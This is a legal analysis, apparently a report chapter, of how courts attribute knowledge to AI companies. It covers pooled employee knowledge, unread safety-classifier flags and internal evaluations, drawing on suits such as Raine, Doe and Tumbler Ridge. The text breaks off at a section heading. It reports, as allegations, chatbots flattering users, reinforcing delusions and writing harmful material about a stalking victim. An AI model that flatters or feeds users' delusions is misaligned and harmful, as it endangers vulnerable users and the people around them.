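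The risk of a mistake could be high when an AI executive is prosecuted. Jurors might spend days reading a dead user's conversations and then have to decide whether the executive had thought the model was 40% or 80% likely to be sycophantic. Knowing that a test could have shown whether it was, they might be tempted to conclude that anyone who failed to run the test must have known the result.

Simons accepts that the doctrine is justified in principle, but he would have courts suspend it until research shows that jurors can apply it accurately and consistently. If courts feel bound to keep using it, he would limit it to defendants who chose not to investigate in order to avoid legal liability or for another highly culpable reason. Under that narrower rule, a court could still treat a developer as knowing what it strongly suspected if the developer cancelled a test to protect itself from lawsuits,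 but not if it postponed the test only to meet a launch date.

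## Can a company know what no single employee knows?

According to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI's Model Behavior team thought the April 2025 update flattered users too much. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in testing. If both accounts are true, did OpenAI know? A company has no mind, so courts have to attribute its employees' knowledge to it. They do this readily when one employee knew all the relevant facts. They disagree about what to do when several employees each knew some of the facts and nobody put them together.

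### When one employee is enough

Under a rule called respondeat superior, a company is legally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. *Prosecuting the Corporate Mind* (Crudo and Schalkwyk, 2017) traces the rule's use in criminal law to a 1909 case about a railroad that had paid illegal rebates. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court saw no good reason why companies shouldn't be charged with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents."

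An employee usually doesn't have to be senior for their knowledge to count as the company's. If one member of the Model Behavior team knew through their work that the update was sycophantic, then for many legal purposes OpenAI knew it too, even if the people who approved the release hadn't heard. A plaintiff who could prove that the team member knew wouldn't need a doctrine that combines what different employees knew.

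The rule leaves a gap when a company divides its work. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives the example of an employee who certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows about the conflict but not about the certification. The company has made a false statement, yet neither employee has lied. The same could happen at an AI developer if one employee writes in a system card that testing found no new problems, while a researcher who knows of a failed test never sees the draft.

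The gap matters less in ordinary injury suits. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law on acting through others, treats an organization as having the combined knowledge of its employees when that knowledge is material to their duties, however it arranges its departments. A developer sued for negligence would therefore gain little by arguing that complaints went to one office while engineers designed the chatbot in another. The serious disputes are about crimes, fraud and punitive damages, where liability depends partly on the company's state of mind.

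### The bank and its good customer

American courts usually trace the idea of pooling employees' knowledge to *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an opinion by Judge Hugh Bownes of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in one lump sum. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

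Failing to file a report was a crime only if the bank acted willfully, meaning that it knew of its duty to report and specifically intended to break the law. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find knowledge in a single employee or in the staff as a whole, because "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know." If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and colleagues knew the other parts, the bank knew all of it.

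The judge instructed the jurors on willfulness separately, in a passage that summaries of the case often omit. They could find that the bank had acted willfully if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference." To assess indifference, they were to consider how the bank had trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings. So pooling employees' knowledge could establish that the bank knew the rule, but the prosecution still needed other evidence that the bank had willfully broken it.

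The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers accused of helping the bank avoid filing, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella.

Bownes upheld the bank's convictions. He reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into compartments, and that a company can't plead innocence because no single employee understood the full significance of what several of them had learned. But individual employees at the bank had understood a great deal. A memo had told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed this with Murphy and Orlandella. Staff suspected that McDonough was a bookie who was structuring his withdrawals to avoid the reports. A former teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once decided not to file a report because McDonough was "a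 good customer."

Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers at the corporate firm Covington & Burling, read the decision as resting on Murphy's willfulness, which would make it an ordinary case of one employee's guilt. This reading is only partly convincing, because the testimony about the good customer concerned one occasion out of 31 and the jury acquitted Murphy. Bownes also found that the jurors could see flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals had to be reported. But the lawyers are right that the court didn't convict a bank whose employees were all innocently ignorant. For an AI developer, the closest parallel would be a company whose staff suspected that a chatbot was harming people and didn't bother to report it, despite instructions to report such suspicions.

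### A law that required the company to connect the facts

Pooling employees' knowledge is easiest to justify when the law requires a company to combine it. On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) natural gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. Federal safety regulations required pipeline operators to gather and integrate their data to identify threats to each line. The U.S. Attorney's Office (2014) indicted PG&E for failing to do this, among other violations, but charged no individuals.

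Prosecutors told the grand jury that PG&E could break the law willfully through the actions of all its employees. PG&E asked Judge Thelton Henderson to dismiss the indictment, arguing that no court had combined the intent of different employees. He refused in December 2015. He reasoned that PG&E had a legal duty, and that if its employees' knowledge showed it was failing in that duty, the company could be said to have willfully disregarded it. He also noted that the prosecutors had not asked the grand jury to combine innocent pieces of information. Henderson relied on *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C.* (1974), in which a trucking company's employees collectively knew that it was violating driver safety rules and the company did nothing.

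Jurors at the trial saw evidence that particular employees had recognized the problem. An engineer had written in an email that the company's mapping system contained "a ton of errors" for three of its lines, according to Courthouse News' *PG&E Knew Pipeline Data Was Flawed, Feds Say*. In August 2016, the jury convicted PG&E of obstructing the investigation and of five of the 11 remaining safety charges, including failing to gather information about threats, as ABC News' *California Utility Guilty Of Obstructing Investigators* (2016) reported. It acquitted the company of the other six, which Egelko (2016) described as charges of deliberately failing to keep proper records.

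Commentators disagree about whether PG&E's conviction rested on pooled intent. Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) reported that the government had won without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. In *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, Steve Solow, a former chief of the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, wrote that the jurors could find willfulness from PG&E's legal duty. But Nyquist and colleagues cite Henderson's July 26, 2016 order on the final instructions, which let the jurors find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Their account is more reliable because it refers to the specific instruction. Pooling intent seems to have helped the indictment survive, but the jury does not seem to have convicted on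 that basis.

The punishment was small for a company of PG&E's size. The Justice Department (2016) put the maximum fine at $500,000 per count, or $3 million for six counts. Henderson also ordered 10,000 hours of community service, outside monitoring of PG&E's compliance program, and advertisements telling the public about its crimes.

Most federal crimes don't come with a duty to integrate data, and without one the government has had less success pooling employees' knowledge to prove what a company knew. In the same courthouse, prosecutors accused FedEx of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. FedEx objected to the theory of collective intent, but the judge let the indictment stand. Prosecutors dropped the case during the trial in June 2016, before he had to settle the final instruction on the subject.

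Federal prosecutors are now less likely to try pooling employees' knowledge again. Nyquist and colleagues report that in December 2025, two senior Justice Department officials said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. One of them warned against holding companies liable for knowledge scattered among their employees. This policy has exceptions, a later administration could reverse it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors. Massachusetts courts allow pooling to prove that a company knew something, but not to prove intent or recklessness. A prosecutor there could use pooling for an offense that requires only knowledge, but not for a manslaughter charge that depends on recklessness.

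### When the company has said something false

The strongest judicial criticism of pooling comes from a case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which had assured the government it had no conflicts of interest. In the 1990s, SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials while also working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, and the jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment and made 17 false statements. The judgment totaled about $6.5 million, of which only $78 was for breaking the contract.

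In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the trial judge told jurors to combine the knowledge of all SAIC's employees into one "collective pool of information." If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, they could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this instruction. Judge David Tatel wrote that it would have allowed the jury to find SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. He called this "negligence or mistake by another name." The court ordered a new trial because the jury could have found that individual employees knew enough, or that SAIC's systems were reckless, but might have relied on the pool instead.

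He distinguished *Bank of New England* partly because Congress had already dealt with companies that keep their departments apart. As the last section explained, the False Claims Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government can use that structure as evidence of either one, but it must still address whether anyone was reckless.

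In a 2003 case about a nuclear contractor, the Fourth Circuit refused to let plaintiffs prove a company's knowledge by combining innocent facts known to different employees. But it didn't require the employee who knew the truth to be the one who made the certification. The court feared that such a requirement would lead companies to set up separate offices to sign documents in ignorance. An AI developer therefore couldn't protect itself by having people who never speak to its researchers write its system cards, if one of those researchers knew that the developer was giving the government a false statement.

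Courts are even less willing to pool employees' knowledge when the plaintiff must prove an intent to deceive. In 2006, a federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had conspired for decades to mislead the public about smoking. When the companies appealed, the D.C. Circuit wrote in 2009 that it was "dubious" that a court can infer an intent to defraud whenever a company's public statements contradict what its employees collectively knew. It still upheld the finding of fraud because ample evidence showed that the executives themselves knew their statements were false. The companies' research files mattered mainly as proof of what information had reached those executives.

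Courts have split on this question in suits by investors, who usually have to show that a company misled them intentionally or recklessly. In 1988, a federal court in New York held that a company has a guilty state of mind only if a single individual does, and the Fifth Circuit has looked to the state of mind of the people who made or approved the misleading statement. The Sixth Circuit seemed to accept a broader theory in 2005, then narrowed it in 2014 to the knowledge of people involved in the statement and of senior managers who ratified, ignored or tolerated it. The Third Circuit declined to choose between the approaches in 2013.

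The Second and Seventh Circuits allow a complaint to proceed without naming who knew a statement was false if the falsehood is so dramatic that someone senior must have known. Judge Richard Posner's hypothetical example, in a 2008 case about the equipment maker Tellabs, was General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. This rule helps investors who can't yet see the company's files, but it doesn't pool employees' knowledge, because the court infers that a real person knew. In 2020, the Second Circuit threw out a complaint about surgical gowns that had allegedly failed safety tests. Some employees knew about the failures, but the investors hadn't connected those employees to the company's reassuring statements.

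By the same reasoning, a claim that a chatbot "passed every safety test" would be easy to attack if the company had never run any. A claim that it "supports users' well-being" would be much harder to attack, since the company's executives might sincerely believe it while a few researchers don't.

### Adding facts is not the same as drawing conclusions

The best-known academic attack on the doctrine is a 1997 article by Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who called aggregate corporate knowledge a mythology. They argued that only a few courts had alluded to it and that it could punish a company for negligence. A company whose departments don't talk to each other may be badly run, but it doesn't necessarily know what they would have worked out together.

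Solow adds that prosecutors don't need pooling to deal with companies that deliberately keep their departments apart, since a manager who does this to avoid the truth is willfully blind. But willful blindness requires someone who already believes the damaging fact is highly probable. A company may separate its teams for convenience and make a lot of money from never finding out what they know collectively. Critics of pooling would call that company negligent, or reckless if it had been warned. Defenders think it gets an unfair advantage over a sole trader, who would have known all the facts.

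In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues that both sides have confused two doctrines. Suppose a customer withdraws $5,500 at one branch of a bank and $5,500 at another. Each teller knows about one withdrawal, and a third employee knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. If a court merely combines what the employees know, the bank knows three separate facts. It doesn't know that it has to file a report, because nobody has recognized that the same customer made both withdrawals, added the amounts and compared the total with the threshold.

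Pooling employees' knowledge is therefore useful only if it attributes conclusions to the company as well as facts. But an unlimited number of conclusions follow from any large body of facts, and a company can't be expected to have drawn them all. A judge who describes the doctrine as pooling only facts, but also attributes conclusions when applying it, may not notice that they are choosing which conclusions count.

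General Motors is a real example. For years, some of its engineers knew that the ignition switch in certain small cars could slip out of position and cut the engine, but they treated this as an inconvenience. Other employees were investigating crashes in which the airbags hadn't inflated. The slipping switch also disabled the airbags, but a 2014 investigation commissioned by the company found that GM had taken years to make the connection. A Wisconsin state trooper had made it in 2007, in a report that ended up in GM's files. GM later agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over the defect, which was blamed for more than 120 deaths.

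Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, proposes that the case for treating a company as having known such a conclusion should be stronger the less effort it would have taken to collect the facts and draw the conclusion, and the more obvious the conclusion would have been to similar companies. On this account, the trooper's report counts heavily against GM, since someone with far fewer resources had already collected the facts and drawn the conclusion.

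Diamantis's account gives judges a way to decide when a company knows something, which the original doctrine doesn't. But courts traditionally consider the cost of a precaution and the practice of other companies when they assess negligence, so Hagemann and Grinstein could reply that he is just calling negligence knowledge. His test still differs from negligence because it starts with facts the company's employees actually had, whereas a company can be negligent for failing to collect facts.

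Relying on peers is also risky in a young industry. If no AI developer compares its complaints with its test results, the comparison may not seem obvious, even if it would take only an afternoon. Negligence law handles this better. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand observed that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Reading a company's mind from its systems

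Australian lawyers have developed a theory that avoids adding up what individual employees know. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company shows its state of mind through the systems it adopts and operates. For example, a system for charging customers after they die reveals an intention to charge dead people, whichever employees set it up. A court can also infer that the company knows whatever it would need to know for the system to work.

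The High Court of Australia considered this kind of evidence in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, whose students could pay for vocational courses with government loans. Outside agents recruited many of them, and some agents signed up people who didn't want a course or didn't understand that they were taking on a debt. The college used to phone recruits to check that they were suitable and withdraw inactive students before they became liable for the loan. In September 2015, with enrollments and revenue falling, it dropped both safeguards. The court held that the college had acted unconscionably, and some of the judges, including Justice Michelle Gordon, drew on Bant's theory.

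The case resembles that of a developer that removes a check on sycophancy because the check reduces return visits. A safeguard is good evidence that the company knew about the danger it was meant to reduce. But the case didn't depend on the theory alone. The court also found that Blake Wills, a senior executive, had been knowingly involved, so at least one person understood the risks.

The theory works best when a company changes its system, as the college did. It could be unfair to a developer that has had safeguards all along. A chatbot that shows suicidal users a helpline number reveals that its maker expects some users to be suicidal, but providing the number is a reason to praise the maker. A release process based only on return visits doesn't reveal that anyone expects injuries. It shows what the company cares about, which may be enough to prove indifference but not practical certainty.

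### Three teams and one chatbot

Suppose a company gives a new version of its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users for a month. The growth team finds that the new version raises return visits by 2%. The behavior team reads some transcripts and comes to think that it flatters users more. The support team receives messages, many of them from relatives, about 30 users in crisis. No team knows what the others have found.

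The support team can't tell whether 30 is a lot, because any large service will have users in crisis and the team doesn't know which of these users had the new version. The growth team has that list but hasn't seen the messages. Someone who matched the messages to the list would find that 24 of the 30 users had the new version. If the version made no difference, a count of 24 or more would occur only about seven times in 10,000. Together with the behavior team's suspicion, this would be an excellent reason to stop the release and investigate, though it wouldn't prove that the chatbot had injured anyone in particular.

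What the company "knows" depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the company knows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attribution | No more than one employee knew, so not the 24 out of 30 |
| Adding facts only | Everything the three teams knew, but still not the 24 out of 30, because nobody counted |
| Adding facts and drawing every conclusion | The 24 out of 30, and anything else that follows from the records |
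| Diamantis's account | Probably the 24 out of 30, since matching two lists is cheap, and more clearly so if other developers do it |
| False Claims Act after *SAIC* | What an individual knew, unless the company was reckless or deliberately ignorant |
| Securities fraud, in most courts | What the speaker, or senior people involved in the statement, knew |
| Bant's theory | Whatever its release process and safeguards take for granted |
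| Punitive damages in California | What an officer, director or managing agent knew |

None of the three teams has strong evidence that the new version is dangerous, but with their evidence pooled, an executive who saw the match and released the version to everyone could be close to certain that more users would end up in crisis. Pooling can't make the underlying evidence any stronger, though. If the behavior team is 80% sure that the new version flatters users more, adding the growth team's figures on return visits doesn't make the company certain of it.

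Now suppose that an analyst on the growth team matches the lists, sees the result and tells nobody. If matching them was part of the analyst's job, the company knows about the 24 out of 30 under ordinary attribution. A plaintiff should therefore look for such a person before arguing for the controversial collective theory. That theory attracted most of the attention in the bank, pipeline and tobacco cases, but identifiable people also knew a great deal.

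An injured user's family may not need either theory to claim negligence, because they can argue that a careful company would have matched the lists.

### Why California doesn't add knowledge together for punitive damages

The analyst's discovery wouldn't be enough for punitive damages in California, where someone with the power to set corporate policy must have been responsible for the malice. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a case about a Ford Bronco that rolled over and killed three members of a family, the appeals court remarked that it was hard to imagine proving malice in a large corporation except by "piecing together knowledge and acts" from across its management. Plaintiffs have cited this remark to argue that they can show the company as a whole acted with malice, without identifying a guilty manager.

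According to the National Law Review's *California Appellate Court Vacates $15 Million Punitive Damages Award*, the evidence in *Romo* showed that Ford had information about the vehicle's dangers, that this information would ordinarily have reached its division executives, and that those executives had the authority to make corporate policy. The jury could therefore infer that particular executives had known of the dangers, even without a document naming them.

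Later decisions have kept *Romo* within those limits. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Superior Court* (2018), victims of a wildfire that started when a tree touched a power line argued that PG&E's tree inspection program was a facade because the company left the work to contractors without making sure they were properly trained. The court rejected their claim for punitive damages under the general statute. It found no evidence that the people who set PG&E's policy had knowingly disregarded safety, even if the program had failed.

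In 2021, another California appeals court threw out $15 million in punitive damages in an asbestos case. Horvitz & Levy, a California appellate law firm, reports that the plaintiffs argued that the entire organization acted with malice. The court replied that they needed evidence that would let a jury infer, without speculating, that the information had "moved upward" to the people who made policy.

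So a plaintiff in California has to show that a policymaker had the knowledge, and can't just combine what different employees knew. In the three-team example, the growth team's figures almost certainly reached the executive who decides on releases, because the company cares about return visits. The complaints may have stopped with the head of support. The figure of 24 out of 30 could not have reached the executive, because nobody had calculated it.

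The plaintiff's best hope would be a document that showed one executive both the return visits and the crisis messages, such as a weekly summary that listed them on separate pages. An executive who read both lists, knew that the behavior team was worried and didn't ask anyone to match them could have consciously disregarded a probable danger. A jury would then be judging that executive's state of mind instead of the company's.

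In a case over the April 2025 update, the emails Altman received in March wouldn't be enough. The plaintiff would also have to show that the Model Behavior team's opinion of the new version reached him or someone else with the power to set release policy, and that this person understood the danger to users.

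## Do automated flags count as the company's knowledge?

Most of the rules for attributing knowledge to a company start with a person who knew something. But AI companies hold a lot of information that nobody has read. They run classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of self-harm, delusion or planned violence and flag those above a set threshold. The software may respond to a flag by showing a helpline number or sending the conversation to a human reviewer, or it may only store the flag. If a user dies after months of flags that no employee read, a court would probably not find that the company actually knew of the danger. It could well find that the company should have known, which is enough for negligence but not for most claims that seek to punish the company.

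### Information a company holds but hasn't read

American law often distinguishes between knowing a fact and having notice of it. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on business transactions that the states have adopted with variations. It charges a company with information from the time the right employee would have received it if the company had kept reasonable routines for passing on significant information. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 comes closer to the problem of unread flags. Under it, an insurer *knows* only what the people deciding whether to take on a risk know, but *ought to know* information that it holds and that those people could readily get. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in a 1996 dispute over contaminated land, treating an organization as knowing information that it had reason to record and later had reason to look up.

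These rules cover contracts and sales, so they wouldn't decide a suit over a death. But a court hearing such a suit could sensibly ask the same questions: whether anyone had a reason to look at the flags, and how easy it would have been to look.

### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. They count 377 messages flagged for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 in April. The parents say OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although its software routinely blocks requests for copyrighted text.

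OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it attributed the death to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The parents describe the flags without alleging that any employee read them. They also allege that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations for patterns, which "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. That allegation is about what OpenAI could have found out, so it fits their negligence claim better than a claim that requires actual knowledge.

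### How much does a flag prove?

Suppose a company has 10 million users, and 10,000 of them are in serious danger of harming themselves. In a given month, its classifier flags 90% of those users and 1% of the rest. That is 9,000 people who are in danger and 99,900 who aren't, so a flagged user has only about an 8% chance of being in danger.

The Raines cite OpenAI's statement that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if one user in 1,000 should be flagged, a classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of users. The Raines also say the tool gave their son Adam's final photograph, which showed a noose, a self-harm score of 0%.

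A second or third flag on the same account may add a lot of evidence that the user is at risk, or very little, depending on why false alarms happen. If they are random, the classifier will seldom flag the same safe user twice. But a novelist writing about suicide, or a nurse asking about overdoses, may set it off every month. The table compares random false alarms with a case where the classifier flags half of the wrongly flagged users again each month.

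| Months in a row with a flag | Chance of danger if false alarms are random | Chance of danger if half of them recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 89% | 14% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 23% |

Raising the threshold can help more than counting flags. Suppose a stricter setting catches half of the users in danger but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would produce 5,000 correct flags and 999 false ones, so a flagged user would have an 83% chance of being in danger.

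The 23 high-confidence flags in the Raine complaint are therefore probably better evidence than the other 354, more than half of which scored 50% or lower. The classifier estimates whether a message contains self-harm content, not what the writer will do, so even a 90% score doesn't mean a 90% chance of suicide. A message about an old self-inflicted injury could correctly get a high score. But if the parents' figures are right, an employee who opened the account would have seen many flagged messages, arriving more and more often, from a user whose age was recorded as 16 by ChatGPT's memory feature.

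The number of flags also affects how much a company can reasonably review. In the example, spending five minutes on each of the 108,900 flagged accounts would take about 57 full-time reviewers every month. Checking only the 5,999 accounts flagged at the stricter setting would take about three. A company might reasonably decline to review every flag, but it would find it much harder to explain why it reviewed none of the strongest ones.

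### General awareness and particular accounts

American copyright law has dealt with a similar problem. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a website from liability for infringing material that users upload, but the site loses this protection if it knows that material is infringing, or is aware of facts that make this apparent, and doesn't promptly remove it. In the leading case, *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), Viacom and other media companies sued over about 79,000 clips that users had uploaded. The Second Circuit held that a site loses protection on this ground only if it is aware of particular infringements, because it can't remove a clip it can't identify.

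YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that these estimates weren't enough by themselves. Emails about particular clips were more damaging. In one exchange, a founder worried about a CNN clip of the space shuttle, and another wanted to leave it up until CNN's lawyers complained. The court sent the case back, partly to determine whether the clips in the emails were among those in the lawsuit.

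OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show indicators of suicidal planning resembles YouTube's 75–80% estimate. People at the company knew the figure, but it didn't identify anyone in danger. An unread flag does identify an account, but no person is aware of it. Neither would be enough under *Viacom*. Even the statute's more objective test, called red-flag knowledge, requires that the company actually be aware of facts that would make the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), the same court held that an employee's watching some of a video that played a recognizable song doesn't by itself meet this test.

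*Viacom* is a poor guide to negligence, though. Under the copyright statute, a site doesn't have to monitor its users to keep its protection, whereas courts expect manufacturers to look for dangers in their own products. And the court held that even under the statute, a site can't be willfully blind to particular infringements.

### When people have reviewed the account

In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who stalked her, and wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her that he used to humiliate her. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI allegedly acted on a flag and told him it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban the same day, writing that it had carefully reviewed the account. The next day, it told him the ban had been a mistake and restored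 his access.

Doe says a human reviewer made that decision despite conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion." If so, OpenAI knew whatever the reviewer had read. But Doe hasn't seen the chat logs. She knows about the ban from emails the man copied her on, and about the titles from a screenshot he sent around September 25. That was almost a month after OpenAI restored the account, so the screenshot doesn't establish that those conversations existed when the reviewer looked. A flag for weapons of mass destruction also gives little warning that someone is stalking a former girlfriend, although police later arrested the man and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats.

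Doe's own warning is better evidence than an automated flag because it made clear who was in danger, which a classifier can leave unclear. On November 13, she wrote to OpenAI's safety and support addresses, identified the man as her stalker and asked the company to ban him. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling." She says she heard nothing more, and the man went on to threaten her life. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a notice generally counts as received once it arrives at the place a company has set up for such notices, whether or not anyone reads it. A court could easily take the same view of Doe's email.

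OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). The company also said it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI agrees that people reviewed the attacker's account. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in that British Columbia town. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's software had detected the attacker's account the previous June. Human reviewers then examined it and OpenAI banned it, but the company didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" it required at the time before contacting police. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to police under its current criteria.

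The plaintiffs dispute what the reviewers concluded. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports their allegation that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some suits allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled such recommendations, which the company denies. If the plaintiffs can prove these allegations, they won't need to argue that an automated flag counts as the company's knowledge, because the reviewers' knowledge would count as OpenAI's under the ordinary rule. A senior executive's decision to overrule the reviewers could also support punitive damages.

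But knowing about a danger doesn't always create a duty to act. In November 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, so a California rule that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten should apply. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

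On December 3, a judge ordered that most of the attacker's chat logs be released on December 8, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). These should help show what the reviewers could have read, but only if the logs come from the first account and predate the ban. The attacker later used a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

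### The people who set up the software

If no one has read a flag, a court can still ask what the system's designers knew. The best precedent is from Singapore. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left very few orders on its market. A program run by the trading firm B2C2 used a fallback price its programmer had set, and sold ether for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But programs had made the trades, and no one at B2C2 had known about them at the time.

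The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked to the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It would have been enough that he knew about that type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it, even if he didn't foresee the exact mistake. Knowledge he gained later would also have counted if he had then left the program running to take advantage. A majority of four judges found Quoine liable, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

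The same approach would focus on whoever chose a classifier's threshold and decided what to do with its flags. Suppose an executive knows that the strongest flags usually come from suicidal users, and decides that nobody will read them. The executive doesn't know about any particular user, but may be consciously disregarding a probable danger to a recognizable group. If the executive is a managing agent, this decision might support punitive damages in California even though the flags themselves didn't count as anyone's knowledge.

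The Singapore court was deciding a contract dispute, and it emphasized that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. A classifier may also give the same message the same score every time, but it learned to score from examples, and no programmer wrote a rule for each score. A chatbot's replies are even harder to predict. The programmer's state of mind is therefore better evidence about a decision to ignore flags than about anything the chatbot wrote.

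In a 2007 case that the Singapore judges discussed, the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies their software had issued, even while the insurers were unaware of them. A company can thus be responsible for what its software does without knowing about it.

### Would companies stop flagging?

If every flag counted as knowledge, a company could reduce its legal risk by switching off its classifiers, and users would lose the helpline messages and human reviews that flags can trigger. Courts and legislators have taken similar concerns seriously. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post partly because it screened messages, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year partly to reverse that result. In *Viacom*, the media companies argued that YouTube's power to remove clips gave it enough control to lose protection under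 the copyright statute. The court disagreed because that statute also requires sites to remove infringing clips.

This is a good argument against treating a single weak flag as knowledge, especially when most flags are false. It is less persuasive against holding a company responsible for ignoring repeated, high-confidence flags. A company that switched off its classifier could still be negligent, since a careful company would have kept it on. If the company switched it off to avoid learning about particular users in danger, that could be willful blindness.

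The opposite rule, which would count only flags that a person has read, also creates a bad incentive because it gives companies a reason to stop people from reading them. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case partly because OpenAI sent the account to human reviewers, which is what most people would want it to do. A rule based on what a reasonable company would have read avoids rewarding either kind of ignorance. It would also have to allow for users' privacy, since few people want strangers reading their conversations because of an 8% chance that they are in danger.

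### Could the model's own recognition count?

The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself recognized the danger. They say it correctly identified injuries in Adam's photographs and told him near the end, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." A court is unlikely to treat this as OpenAI's knowledge, even though the reply says "I know." Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and can't be agents, so there is no agent whose knowledge a court could attribute to the company.

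A model may also represent a user's distress internally without mentioning it. The model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers, and researchers can sometimes train a small program, called a probe, to detect from those numbers whether the user is upset. If nobody has built such a probe, employees can't look the information up, so it is further from being the company's knowledge than a stored score is. Once the company runs a probe and saves the results, those results are like any other automated flags.

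There is a reasonable argument for going further. A company knows about 23 alarming messages if a human moderator reads them, but in law it knows less if it gives the same job to software that detects the same danger. That difference will become harder to defend as companies hand over more of this work. The British approach to insurers suggests a rule under which a company ought to know what its software has recorded if the people responsible for safety could readily look it up. This rule wouldn't require treating the software as an employee.

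For now, the model's apparent recognition of danger is more useful as evidence about its design than as evidence of what OpenAI knew. If ChatGPT could identify a dangerous injury in a photograph, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI could have built it to end the conversation or direct the user to emergency help at that point.

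## How do internal studies and evaluations prove knowledge in court?

Suppose a researcher at an AI company makes a slide reporting that the company's chatbot endorsed a delusion in 22% of test conversations. The company releases the chatbot anyway, and a year later the family of an injured user sues. The slide could be the family's best exhibit, but their lawyers first have to obtain it, persuade the judge to admit it, and find someone who can explain it to the jury. Even then, it shows only what the researcher knew. To win punitive damages, the family has to connect the slide to the people who approved the release.

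### From a researcher's slide to the jury

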